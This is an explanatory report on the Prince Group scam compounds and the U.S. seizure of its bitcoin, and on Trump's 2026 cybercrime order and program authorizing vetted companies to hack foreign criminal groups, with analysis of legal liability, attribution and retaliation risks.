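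Prince Group ran more than 100 businesses in over thirty countries, including hotels, property developers and a bank. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025) alleges that its largest profits came from fraud, much of it carried out in at least ten compounds in Cambodia. Migrants who had come looking for work lived there in dormitories behind high walls and barbed wire, and guards and managers forced them to run scams under threat of violence. Prosecutors say Chen approved the beating of one person who had "caused trouble" but said not to kill him.

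The main scam was "pig butchering", named after the practice of fattening a pig before slaughter. A worker texts a stranger, often pretending to have the wrong number, and keeps chatting for weeks or months before mentioning a profitable cryptocurrency investment. The victim sends money to what looks like a trading platform and watches the balance rise. A small withdrawal goes through, which builds confidence. When the victim tries to withdraw a large sum, the platform demands taxes or fees first, and then the scammers stop replying.

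The compounds ran these frauds on an industrial scale. Chen kept documents on two facilities where 1,250 phones controlled 76,000 social media accounts. Workers received written advice on building rapport with victims, including a warning that pictures of very beautiful women would make an account look fake. One ledger recorded the building and floor where each fraud was run. A network in New York helped by opening bank accounts for shell companies, and between May 2021 and August 2022 it moved more than $18 million from over 250 American victims.

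Prosecutors also allege that Prince Group bribed officials in several countries, including some in China's security ministries, to warn it of police raids. An associate of Chen's boasted that crackdowns on the compounds never affected the group.

### How investigators traced the bitcoin

Every bitcoin transaction appears on the blockchain, a public ledger that shows which addresses sent and received the coins but not who controls those addresses. Only someone with an address's private key, which works like a password, can move its coins.

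The FBI traced the coins backwards from the 25 addresses that held them in December 2020. It found that someone had repeatedly split large sums among many addresses and then merged them again, which has no obvious business purpose. In one case, coins from a bitcoin mining operation passed through 22 addresses before being combined in one. Coins from a cryptocurrency exchange passed through 27 others to the same address, in amounts and at times that closely matched the mined coins. The likely aim was to make money from the exchange look newly mined. Chen had kept his own diagram of one such route.

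Mining is useful to a launderer because it produces coins with no history. Prosecutors say Chen used stolen money to pay for mining companies, including LuBian. A normal mining operation's addresses receive at least 80 percent of their coins from new mining, but LuBian's received only 30 percent that way.

Much of the bitcoin came through a Chinese exchange that does not answer US legal requests, so the FBI could see coins leaving the exchange but could not get its records of who owned them. Another large share was newly mined, so no victim had sent it. The government's case therefore depends more on Chen's records, the suspicious transfers, and the difference between his wealth and Prince Group's lawful income than on tracing victims' money into his wallets. Internal documents suggest that the lawful businesses took in at most several hundred million dollars a year. The associate who had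 boasted about the crackdowns also said that in 2018 the group was making more than $30 million a day from fraud and related crimes.

### How did the government get the coins?

Tracing bitcoin does not give anyone control of it. If coins are at an exchange, a court can order the company to freeze them. Chen kept these coins in his own wallets, so the government needed the private keys, or needed someone who had the keys to hand over the coins. Prosecutors have not said which happened. They wrote in the complaint only that the coins moved to other addresses and are now in American custody.

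Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) reports that someone took the coins from LuBian in December 2020, when they were worth about $3.5 billion. The coins then stayed put until June 2024, when someone moved them to new wallets. The owner of those wallets was unknown until the United States revealed in October 2025 that it had the coins.

One theory is that LuBian generated its keys badly. A private key is a random number so large that nobody can guess it, but if the software picks from too small a range, an outsider can try every possibility. That would explain how a thief got in without identifying the thief. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency has said that the theft was probably a "state-level hacker operation" led by the United States. Beijing has obvious reasons to make this accusation. Ari Redbord of the blockchain research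 company TRM Labs thinks it remains unclear whether a government, an outside hacker or an insider took the coins. James McGovern, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg that the government has good reason to keep its methods secret because disclosing them could compromise future investigations.

How the government got the keys affects what the seizure shows about American cyber power. If American hackers took the coins in 2020, they carried out one of the most lucrative offensive cyber operations ever, five years before the White House touted it. If the government instead got the keys from an informant or a confiscated computer, the seizure was ordinary police work. The coins last moved while Joe Biden was president, so the present administration may have contributed mainly the indictment and the court case.

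Chen's lawyers have asked the court to dismiss the forfeiture and make the government explain itself. They also point out that the coins had already left Chen's wallets by the time of the 2021 and 2022 scams that prosecutors describe in detail, so the coins cannot include money from those scams. This weakens the government's examples more than its whole case, because prosecutors say the fraud began in about 2015.

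Some of the evidence of violence looks weaker. *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure*, an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that prosecutors presented a photograph of a man tied to a chair as an example of Prince Group's methods, but that it came from a 2020 post on a Mongolian website about an unrelated medical mishap. A man shown bleeding in another photograph told the journalists that he had hurt himself in a drunken fight in 2015. Prince Group's representatives arranged that interview, but an outside expert in image forensics confirmed that he was the man in the picture. These errors do not disprove the financial evidence, but they make it harder to accept prosecutors' other claims without checking them.

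### What happened to Chen, the money and the victims

Cambodian and Chinese police arrested Chen in Cambodia on 6 January 2026 and sent him to China. Two days later, Cambodia's central bank put Prince Bank into liquidation, as Seoung (2026) reported in *National Bank Liquidates Prince Bank After Tycoon Extradition*. Chinese authorities formally arrested Chen in July on charges that include intentional injury, for which he could face the death penalty, according to CNA's *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*. Cambodia also sent two of his associates to China. A third, Hu Shi, is in custody in Japan. Caixin Global's *Unmasking the Architect of a Global Cybercrime Empire* (2026) reports that the US Treasury sanctioned Hu, eight other people, and 26 companies and other entities in June.

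Prince Group has lost its leader and its bank, but the United States has little chance of trying Chen while China holds him. The Bureau's *How a $15 Billion Fujian Scam Empire That Preyed on Americans* notes that, oddly, he is now held by the same Chinese ministry whose officers he allegedly bribed. American investigators are unlikely to learn much about those officers from a trial in China.

The bitcoin had fallen in value to about $9 billion by March 2026. By June the forfeiture case had more than 400 filings. Some are from victims of terrorism who have won American judgments against Iran and argue that the coins are partly Iranian because LuBian also mined in Iran. Prosecutors call the connection to Iran tenuous, but in March a judge allowed people injured in the attacks of 11 September 2001 to pursue their claim, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Approximately 127,271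 bitcoin* (2025). The court does not appear to have made a final decision on who owns the coins.

Scam victims are in a weak position to claim the coins. They must show a legal right to them in court, which usually means tracing the stolen money into Chen's wallets. The launderers worked hard to make that impossible, and anyone who lost money after December 2020 cannot do it. *Byteing Back* (Cioffi, 2026) reports that the court accepted claims filed after the original deadline of 15 December 2025. But the Justice Department has moved quickly to reject claims from hundreds of people. Daniel Thornburgh, a lawyer for some of them, spent a week in Cambodia interviewing former compound workers and still could not connect his clients' losses to the coins.

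Victims who lose in court could still get some money back. If the government wins, it can distribute the money through a separate process called remission, which has looser rules but is at the department's discretion. Victims' lawyers worry that the coins will instead go to the Strategic Bitcoin Reserve, which Trump created in March 2025 to hold forfeited bitcoin as a long-term investment. *Victim's Attorney*, an EIN Presswire press release from a law firm seeking such clients, explains that bitcoin enters the reserve only once a forfeiture is final. In a different cryptocurrency case, the department's lawyers argued that victims did not deserve to recover money they had sent voluntarily, even if scammers had misled them, a argument that would rule out most victims of pig butchering.

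### What Executive Order 14390 requires

Trump's order could help those victims, and it also sets out how the government should pursue future networks like the Prince Group. Published in the Federal Register as *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026), the order covers ransomware, phishing, investment fraud and sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). Under the order, American policy is to answer such attacks with law enforcement, diplomacy and "potential offensive actions".

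Three tasks have deadlines:

| Task | Who is responsible | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the government's operational, technical, diplomatic and regulatory tools against foreign criminal groups | State, Treasury, the Pentagon, Justice and Homeland Security | 5 May |
| Recommend whether and how to set up a program to repay victims | The attorney general | 4 June |
| Send the president an action plan that names the groups behind scam centers and cybercrime and proposes how to dismantle them | The same five departments | 4 July |

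The action plan must also explain how the Justice Department and Homeland Security, with the Pentagon's support, will use the skills and intelligence of private security companies to track and disrupt criminals. Without setting a deadline, the order also requires the attorney general to keep prioritizing prosecutions for online fraud and CISA to help state and local governments protect themselves. It provides no new money.

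To coordinate this work, the order adds a cyber team to the National Coordination Center. Trump had ordered the center's creation in a January 2025 order on immigration, to direct task forces against cartels, gangs and human smuggling. Like those targets, scam compounds depend on trafficked people and laundered money. Ransomware groups have less in common with those targets, because their members often work from home in countries that will not extradite them, and investigating them takes technical specialists more than border agents.

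The order's toughest section concerns countries that tolerate cybercriminals. The secretary of state must demand that they act against the groups and cooperate with American police. If they refuse, the United States can cut aid, impose sanctions or trade penalties, deny visas, and expel diplomats involved in the schemes. The order does not define "tolerate", which makes Cambodia hard to classify. Prosecutors cite estimates that the Cambodian scam industry earns $12.5 billion to $19 billion a year, which would be hard to do without official protection. But Cambodia also arrested Chen, the industry's most wanted man, and handed him to China. American officials could treat this as the enforcement they had demanded or as a failure to cooperate with them.

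Trade penalties would seriously threaten Cambodia, which sells a large share of its exports to the United States, but not Russia, where many ransomware groups are based. Treasury's June sanctions targeted Chen's associates and their companies, not a government that had sheltered them.

*White House Announces Cybercrime Executive Order* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advises businesses to watch whether a fund for victims is created and who would be eligible. The order only asks for a recommendation on creating one, which Trump can ignore. Even if he accepts it, the fund could repay victims only as far as existing law allows and only with money taken from the groups that defrauded them, so victims of a gang that nobody has caught would get nothing.

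### What the order has produced so far

The public record does not show whether the agencies met any of the three deadlines. None of the work has to be published, and both the action plan and the recommendation on victims go to the president. The White House's November list of achievements includes the plan against scam centers. This suggests that the plan went ahead, but not that it was ready by 4 July or that the team at the coordination center has started work.

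The clearest result so far is the August 2026 memorandum on vetted companies, which builds on what the order says about the private sector.

The FBI's strategy of September 2026 is the main follow-up for law enforcement. It matters to criminal cases chiefly because the bureau's remote tools are useful against people who hide their location or live where the FBI cannot arrest them. A judge must approve each operation, which provides at least some outside check. The public knows of no similar check on the military's operations. Since the bureau's plans for individual countries are mostly classified, outsiders will have to judge the effort by the cases it brings.

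### Do takedowns, seizures and sanctions reduce cybercrime?

Prince Group's history suggests that taking a criminal group's savings is not enough to stop it while its leaders are free and its business still makes money. The group lost $3.5 billion in bitcoin in December 2020, whoever took it, and kept operating. Prosecutors describe scams at its compounds in 2021 and 2022, bribery in 2023, and a search in July 2024 for an employee who had run off with some of the illicit profits. The group collapsed only after the indictment and sanctions of October 2025 and Chen's arrest three months later.

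The rest of the industry is also much larger than Prince Group. Prosecutors cite estimates that more than 350,000 people work in scams in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, and that the syndicates earn $50 billion to $75 billion a year. Even at its peak value, the seized bitcoin was worth at most about a third of the syndicates' estimated annual income.

Americans' reported losses from online crime were rising fast before the seizure. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $10.3 billion in losses in 2022, $12.5 billion in 2023 and $16.6 billion in 2024. Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounted for $5.8 billion of the 2024 total. Earlier enforcement did not stop the growth, though losses might have grown faster without it. The totals also leave out losses by the many victims who never contact the FBI. For ransomware, the center recorded only about $12 million in losses in 2024, while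 the blockchain research company Chainalysis counted more than $800 million in payments. The center's ransomware figures also usually exclude the cost of lost business. If the order's public alerts persuade more people to file complaints, reported losses could rise even as actual losses fall.

Ransomware payments are easier to measure, because the blockchain records them whether or not the victim reports them. Chainalysis found that they fell by about 35 percent, from $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024. In February 2024, British and American police took over the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. Payments to LockBit fell by about 79 percent in the second half of that year. Police also found that the group had kept data from victims who had paid to have it deleted, which gave later victims a reason not to pay.

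The takedown probably contributed to the fall, but it is hard to say how much, because companies were also getting better at restoring their systems from backups. One good year is also weak evidence of a lasting change, since payments dropped sharply in 2022 and then reached a record in 2023. The number of victims named on ransomware groups' websites rose in 2024, so criminals seem to have attacked more organizations and collected less from them. This is an improvement for companies that can recover on their own, but a hospital that has to turn patients away is no better off.

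The gangs also recover quickly. LockBit had a new website within a week. Most of these gangs rent their software to outside hackers, called affiliates, who can switch suppliers when one goes down. Many of LockBit's affiliates appear to have done so. The BlackCat group's leaders responded to an FBI operation in December 2023 by lifting their ban on attacking hospitals. Two months later, an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments across the United States. Pharmacies and clinics could not get paid for weeks. The company paid a $22 million ransom, and BlackCat's leaders then disappeared with the money.

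The most careful research concerns a lesser crime, the sale of denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Ben Collier, Daniel Thomas and colleagues compared five years of attack records with the dates of police actions. Taking down a single service reduced attacks only briefly. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined many takedowns with arrests cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), by Anh Vu and several of the same researchers, studied a larger international campaign that began in 2022. Over half the services seized in the first wave returned, after a median of one day, but their new sites attracted far fewer visitors. The first wave temporarily reduced attacks by 20 to 40 percent, but the second had little effect.

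These studies can separate the effect of a takedown from the general trend because there are thousands of attacks every day. Ransomware attacks and scams run from compounds are rarer and take longer to come to light, so nobody has comparable figures for them. Still, both studies suggest that police need to take down many services at once, and do so repeatedly, and that the benefit lasts weeks or months.

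Sanctions seem to work mainly by making criminals harder to pay. After the Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp, a Russian group, in 2019, American victims risked penalties for paying it. The group's hackers then switched to other ransomware, including LockBit's, to hide their role in attacks. Switching took effort, but they stayed in business.

Some operations help victims even when they do not weaken the criminals for long. The FBI spent seven months secretly inside the Hive ransomware group's network before shutting it down in January 2023. During that time it gave decryption keys to more than 300 victims under attack, which it says saved them about $130 million in ransom demands. This benefit is much easier to prove than deterrence, because each victim with a key could restore its files without paying.

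Freezing stolen money quickly can have a similar effect. North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance around 29 October 2026. Within four weeks, the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, according to a Justice Department statement carried in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*. On 23 November, prosecutors filed to forfeit $1.1 billion of it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That portion was in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar and issued by the American company Circle. Circle can freeze USDC anywhere, so investigators did not need the thieves' private keys, which they would have needed for bitcoin.

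The hackers may still keep more than $3 billion, which is more than North Korean hackers stole in all of 2025, by Chainalysis's estimate. Even after one of the fastest recoveries on record, they would have a strong incentive to try again.

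## Private companies: the program to hack foreign criminal groups under federal control

Takedowns of criminal networks seem to work best when police carry out many at once and repeat them, and the federal government is short of people who can do that. The White House promised in its strategy to "unleash the private sector" but did not say whether companies would do any of the hacking. Trump settled that on 12 August 2026, when he ordered a program that lets vetted companies break into the systems of foreign criminal groups as contractors of the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security.

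### Hack back, letters of marque and a denial

Supporters of hacking back had tried for years to make it legal. In 2017 Representative Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have let the victim of a hack enter the attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack. The bill required victims to notify the FBI first and barred them from destroying other people's data. The House never voted on it or on a second version introduced in 2019. Many security companies condemned such bills as a dangerous precedent, according to CyberScoop's *Trump turns to private sector in offensive hacking operations memo* (2026).

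Others wanted to revive letters of marque, the licenses that governments once gave private ships to attack enemy trade. The Constitution gives Congress the power to grant them, and American privateers last used them in the War of 1812. A privateer posted a bond for good behavior, chose which enemy ships to attack, and kept what it captured if a court approved. Two Republican congressmen have proposed cyber "privateers" since Trump returned to office, according to WNYC's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*. One of them, David Schweikert of Arizona, introduced a bill in August 2025 that would let the president license private parties to seize cybercriminals abroad and their property, but Congress has not passed it.

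Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* reported in February 2026 that companies were already wondering how far they could go against hackers without the protection of a government contract. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) describes speculation before the strategy's release that it might authorize companies to hack back. The strategy did not, but its one sentence about disrupting adversary networks kept the speculation going.

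Later in March, Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn't pushing companies to conduct cyber offense*. He wanted them to share what they saw on their networks so that the government could respond. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, described the same division of labor at the event. He said that every FBI operation to degrade foreign hackers' capacity had begun with a victim who came forward.

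Defense One (2026) reported in April that companies were already bidding for offensive work and that many backed the policy but wanted to know where defense ended and offense began. Some executives predicted that the government would eventually hire companies to support its operations.

They were right, and Cairncross's denial was only partly correct. The August program is not hack back, because no company may act on its own authority, nor is it a system of letters of marque, because officials must approve each operation and the companies get no share of what they seize. But besides sharing information, the companies will break into other people's computers, which is hard to distinguish from taking part in an offensive campaign.

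### What companies may do, and to whom

The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts the program in the National Coordination Center, which also coordinates work under the March order on cybercrime. A director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security jointly run it.

Companies can carry out two kinds of operation. A "Cyber Surveillance Operation", in effect cyber espionage, means secretly entering a system without its owner's permission to collect information, including information for a later attack. It may involve small or temporary changes needed to get in and stay hidden. A "Cyber Effects Operation" means manipulating, disrupting, degrading or destroying a system, the data on it, or physical equipment it controls. Examples range from deleting a gang's stolen files to shutting down the electricity in a scam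 compound.

The program targets "Cyber-Enabled Transnational Criminal Organizations", defined as any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, an American or American interests. The definition sets no minimum size or amount of damage, so it covers small groups as well as large syndicates. It excludes a group that is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under a foreign government's direction. Officials must assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

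### Vetting and approval

To join, a company must show technical skill, secure premises, reliable staff and "proven performance of cyber operations". American law has long reserved most offensive hacking for the government, so the firms most likely to have such a record are those that already work for the military or the intelligence agencies. In *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, Cooper and Chertoff (2026) expect the participants to be standard defense contractors and a newer group of small offensive-security firms. The two lawyers think companies that are often hacked are more likely to supply information than to do the hacking. Trump ordered the directors to keep the program open to small firms as well as large ones.

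Each company signs a contract with one of the two departments. The department may require a bond of at least $1 million, which it can keep if the company breaks the contract. The memorandum leaves that decision to the departments, although some early news reports described the bond as compulsory. For a large contractor, $1 million is a small sum, and it would cover little of the damage if the company disabled a foreign hospital's systems by mistake. The threat of expulsion may matter more, since the directors must review each company's place in the program at least once a year.

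Before a company can act, it has to submit a package that identifies the target and explains what it wants to do. Other departments and the intelligence agencies then check whether the plan would interfere with their own work. The directors review every package and, if they agree, give the company written approval and direction. Cooper and Chertoff compare this consultation to the Obama-era directive on offensive operations that Trump abolished in 2018 because it slowed down the military. The administration seems to want more caution with hacking by contractors than with hacking by the military.

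The directors may not approve an operation that would have "Critical Outcomes", meaning that it is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff note that the public text does not specify whether someone more senior could approve such an operation or whether the ban is absolute. The directors would also have to judge from thousands of miles away whether harm is "likely". For example, cutting power to a scam compound where hundreds of captive workers live might injure nobody, or it might trap people behind electric locks during a fire.

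If a company discovers that it has gone beyond what the directors approved, it must stop the operation, limit the information it keeps about any Americans affected, and immediately report to the coordination center. The center then informs the Justice Department. The memorandum gives three examples of such mistakes, which are targeting an American, a computer in the United States, or a computer that an American controls. If the company discovers an imminent attack on American critical infrastructure, it must report that too.

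### An example: the hospital and the third server

Suppose a ransomware gang encrypts the files of a hospital in Ohio and threatens to publish its patients' records. The hospital has a commercial agreement with a participating company and sends it the ransom note, a copy of the malware, the bitcoin address for the ransom, and logs of the internet addresses the malware contacted. The memorandum allows this because the hospital collected the information in the normal course of its business.

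The hospital still has to be careful when it shares data with these companies, because Trump did not give victims any new protection from privacy law or lawsuits for doing so. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may offer some protection, but Congress has repeatedly let it lapse or extended it for only a few months. The hospital's lawyers would probably want to remove patients' details before sending anything.

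The company traces the addresses to three rented servers, which appear to be in Moldova, the Netherlands and Malaysia. So far it has done only ordinary research. If it finds a working password for one of the servers in the malware, it cannot use the password yet, because logging in would be unauthorized access. It therefore proposes one operation to enter the servers secretly and look for decryption keys and signs of other victims, and a second to delete the stolen records and disable the servers.

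Officials now look for reasons to refuse or delay. The FBI may already be inside the gang's network and giving decryption keys to victims, as it did with Hive, and a takedown would end that. An intelligence agency may be using one of the servers to watch somebody else. The State Department may point out that Dutch police would probably seize the server in the Netherlands if the FBI asked. The Justice Department has to check whether any step needs a judge's permission. Officials must also look for clear intelligence that the gang works for a government. In this case nobody finds a reason to object, and the company receives written approval for both operations.

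It enters the first two servers and copies the decryption keys, which the hospital can use to restore its files. It then discovers that the Malaysian address only forwards traffic. The third server is in a data center in Virginia, where the gang rents it under a false name.

The company has to stop the whole operation, not just its work on the American server, so it probably cannot go on to delete the records from the other two servers. It reports the discovery to the coordination center, which informs the Justice Department. Prosecutors can ask a judge for a warrant requiring the data center's owner to hand over the server's contents. That should produce better evidence than a break-in would, perhaps including payment records that identify the person who rented the server. But a warrant takes time, and if the gang notices the company's intrusion, it can copy the hospital's records elsewhere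 before prosecutors get the server's contents.

The outcome is worse if the company finds out after it has disabled the Virginia machine. If the machine also held a local business's accounts, the business would want compensation. Cooper and Chertoff point out that the memorandum does not make clear what the Justice Department would do next or what remedy an affected American would have.

Discoveries like this will probably be common. Criminals rent American servers because they are fast and cheap, and other hackers hide behind hijacked American devices, as Volt Typhoon does.

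### Why the hacking might be legal

The main legal obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the federal law against hacking (section 1030 of the criminal code). It forbids entering a computer without authorization, exceeding authorized access, and knowingly sending code that damages a computer. Penalties range from up to a year in prison for simple trespass to life if intentional damage causes a death, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law has no exception for victims. The Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* explains that the provisions against hacking also appear to prohibit hacking back.

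Trump's memorandum doesn't change the act, which only Congress can do. The program relies on an exemption in section 1030(f), which allows any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement or intelligence agency. Officials appear to have designed the program to fit those words. Companies act only on behalf of the Justice Department or Homeland Security, under supervision, with written approval, and as part of a federal law enforcement operation. On this reading, the exemption covers a contractor who breaks into the gang's server in Moldova because the contractor is carrying out the department's activity.

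That may be correct, but no court has decided whether the exemption protects a private company hired to do the hacking. The exemption also covers only activity that is "lawfully authorized", so the department must have the legal power to carry out the operation. Courts have had little reason to explain what that means. When the FBI disrupts a botnet, it usually gets a warrant, works with police in the countries concerned, or does both, which settles the question of legal authority in advance. The military and the NSA, which are not law enforcement agencies, carry out most other American offensive operations. Cooper and Chertoff think that whether a company would need a judge's approval is unsettled and probably depends on where and how the company operates.

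A future administration could also read the exemption more narrowly. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so a company that acts in 2027 could still be charged after Trump leaves office. Written approval would be a strong defense, and jurors might hesitate to convict someone for doing what the Justice Department had asked. But a company that exceeded its approval would not have that defense.

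### Who is liable when something goes wrong?

Even if section 1030(f) protects companies from federal prosecution, it does not dispose of several other legal risks.

**State law.** States have their own laws against hacking. Federal officers have some protection from state prosecution for acts within their duties. The Supreme Court established this in *In re Neagle* (1890), after California charged a federal marshal with murder for shooting a man who had attacked one of the Court's justices. It is unclear whether this protection extends to companies.

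Written approval from Washington has no legal force in Moldova or the Netherlands. Paul Rosenzweig, a Homeland Security official under George W. Bush, told NPR that the companies' work abroad would "assuredly" break the domestic laws of many countries. Employees who took part could be arrested while traveling. Experts interviewed for The Record's *Trump taps cyber firms to go on offensive against criminals* (2026) compared this risk to that of a Chinese man whom Italian police arrested while he was on vacation. Italy extradited him to the United States, where he is accused of hacking American companies for a firm that worked for the Chinese government.

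**Lawsuits.** Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026) warns that the program does not protect companies from civil claims. A company that disrupts an innocent business's server could be sued for hacking, negligence or damage to intellectual property. Contractors can sometimes share the government's immunity, but the Supreme Court recently limited this in a case about the military contractor Fluor. Cooper and Chertoff read the decision to mean that a contractor cannot claim immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorize. In the hospital example, the company would have a reasonable defense if it had disabled only the servers listed in its package, but a poor one if it had followed the gang onto a fourth server on its own initiative. Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026) gave companies a similar warning in October in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber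 Operators*.

If an operation leads to charges against a gang member, the defense can demand to know how investigators got the evidence. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring fear that companies would have to reveal their code and the undisclosed software flaws they rely on, and that their employees would have to testify. An exploit loses most of its value once it becomes public, so companies may prefer operations that won't lead to a trial, even though the program is supposed to serve law enforcement.

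The memorandum does not address insurance or pay. Many cyber insurance policies exclude hostile acts between states, and an insurer might argue that this excludes retaliation for a federal hacking operation. The departments will probably have to pay the companies, because the Antideficiency Act generally forbids federal agencies to accept free services, but Trump provided no money for this. The act also generally prevents an agency from promising to cover a contractor's losses without limit, so the departments will have difficulty solving the liability problem by contract.

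It is also unclear who would be responsible if a company followed its instructions but the intelligence behind them was wrong. Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, told Defense One that companies would probably want written assurances that the government had approved the target and that the program covered their actions.

### Criminals with government ties

A company that hacks the wrong criminal gang creates a legal problem for itself, while hacking a foreign intelligence service would create a diplomatic problem for the United States. The presumption that a group is independent of any government is meant to let the program proceed without proof that may never be available. It works best for groups like Prince Group, which allegedly bribed officials but ran its own business, and much less well for groups in Russia.

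Russian intelligence services tolerate, protect and sometimes recruit criminal hackers without fully controlling them. The Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) describes a mixture of state decisions, Kremlin permissiveness, entrepreneurship, petty corruption and incompetence. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* gives two examples. In 2017 the Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing and protecting criminal hackers who had broken into Yahoo. One of those hackers also hacked for his own profit. The Treasury says Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of Evil Corp, worked for the FSB and took on projects for the Russian state while his group stole money.

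Evil Corp would probably count as a legitimate target. It may do some work for Russian intelligence, but the memorandum excludes only groups that a government runs entirely or that form part of it. The Yahoo hackers are harder to classify. FSB officers directed them for part of the time, and a company that entered their computers then could have found itself inside a Russian intelligence operation. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in Barack Obama's White House, told Defense One that working out the exact relationship between hackers and the Russian government is "often impossible". If so, officials will often lack clear intelligence and will have to treat the group as independent.

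The presumption determines what American officials may approve, but it does not change who is using the server, and Russia has no obligation to accept it. If a company damaged an FSB system, Russia could respond as it would to any other American operation against its government.

Daniel also saw a possible advantage in the ambiguity. The United States could attack a known gang and leave Moscow to "either acknowledge a relationship or let the group take the damage". This would turn Russia's habit of denying responsibility against it. But the tactic requires choosing targets carefully, and Daniel warned that the consequences would be much greater if a company accidentally hit undercover Russian personnel. The Kremlin could also retaliate without acknowledging anything, for example by encouraging another gang to attack American companies.

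Officials may avoid the problem by not approving operations in Russia. In early 2025, multiple outlets reported that Cyber Command had been ordered to pause planning offensive operations against Russia, according to Axios' *Editing Russia out of the U.S. cyber playbook* (2025). The administration was then seeking talks about the war in Ukraine. Representative Don Bacon, who chairs the House panel on military cyber policy, later confirmed a brief pause in operations. Trump was still in regular contact with Vladimir Putin in summer 2026, and the State Department has a say in the new program. If the department vetoes operations in Russia whenever talks become sensitive, the companies will be unable to target many of the most damaging ransomware gangs.

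The same problem arises in milder form with other countries. The Record reported that State Department officials have found evidence linking many of the Chinese gangs that run scam centers in Southeast Asia to Chinese government projects. Under the presumption, officials could also have treated the hackers who stopped water pumps in Minnesota in July as ordinary criminals, unless they had clear intelligence that Iran was running the group. Cooper and Chertoff suspect that the presumption may be partly meant to reach such proxies, whose ties to a state are hard to prove.

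### The case for using companies

The White House justifies the program mainly by the scale of the crime. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), puts Americans' reported losses at more than $20.8 billion in 2025, about a quarter more than the FBI counted for 2024. Companies also have people and knowledge that the government lacks. Cyber Command struggles to fill its existing teams, while security firms respond to thousands of break-ins a year and often see a gang's new servers before any agency does.

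Joshua Steinman, who handled cyber policy on the National Security Council in Trump's first term, told NPR that the private sector's faster pace could add to American capabilities if officials proceeded carefully. "The point of this is to get started," he said. The research on denial-of-service attacks gives his argument some support, because repeated takedowns worked best and extra teams could make them easier to sustain.

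The approval process may keep the government from benefiting from the companies' speed, because closer supervision slows them down. Every package has to pass through two departments and a consultation with military, diplomatic and intelligence officials, while a gang can rent a new server in minutes. Trump told the coordination center to automate parts of the process where it can, but the directors still have to review each package themselves. Daniel said he knew of no precedent for coordinating government decisions and private operations in near real time.

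The companies could still be useful for surveillance. Arthur Tellis, a former Pentagon staffer, told NPR that they would probably be better at it than at disrupting criminal businesses. Surveillance is also less likely to damage third parties' systems, and it can produce decryption keys for victims, which were the clearest benefit of the Hive operation.

Companies can also act against criminals without hacking them. Since 2010 Microsoft has repeatedly asked American courts for control of internet domains that botnets use, which cuts the criminals off from the hijacked devices. A judge supervises these cases, and they leave a public record. But they work only where the court has authority over the company that manages the domain, and an American court usually has no authority over a server in Moldova. The new program would add most to existing methods in places like that where the local police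 will not help.

### Wrong targets, retaliation and billable threats

Some of the most pointed criticism comes from people who have done similar work. Nick Carr, technical director of Microsoft's threat intelligence center, ran its cybercrime and ransomware team for almost four years. He wrote that few organizations, including some government agencies, can repeatedly identify the right criminals, according to Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*. Gangs share tools, rename themselves, and work through computers that belong to other victims. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode, said he did not want to target a data center and take down a transportation company's or hospital's servers.

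Supporters can reply that the program is designed to catch such errors, since officials with access to secret intelligence must check each target. Carr himself thought the program could reduce the problem if it led to better attribution. Justin Sherman, who runs a research firm in Washington, was less sure, because companies have only some of the information and agencies can share only some of what they know. "You're bound to get it wrong some of the time," he told Defense One. But he thinks the United States should do more against Russian hackers despite this uncertainty.

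The risk of retaliation is the objection most likely to keep companies away. When the FBI took over the Flax Typhoon group's botnet in 2024, hackers in China attacked the bureau's servers, and Crowell & Moring report that they stopped once they realized they were fighting the FBI. A company with a few hundred employees would deter them less. Keeping its name secret would help only until someone leaked it or the gang worked it out. Others could suffer too, as when BlackCat responded to the FBI by allowing attacks on hospitals. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that adversaries who work with criminals could step up their own campaigns against participating companies and others.

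Lukasz Olejnik, an independent security researcher, worried more about conflict between states, because an operation that destroys equipment might hit systems linked to a foreign government. The ban on Critical Outcomes reduces this risk. The research on escalation is also fairly reassuring, but it concerns operations by states, and a government that discovers an American company in its networks might not believe the company was targeting only criminals.

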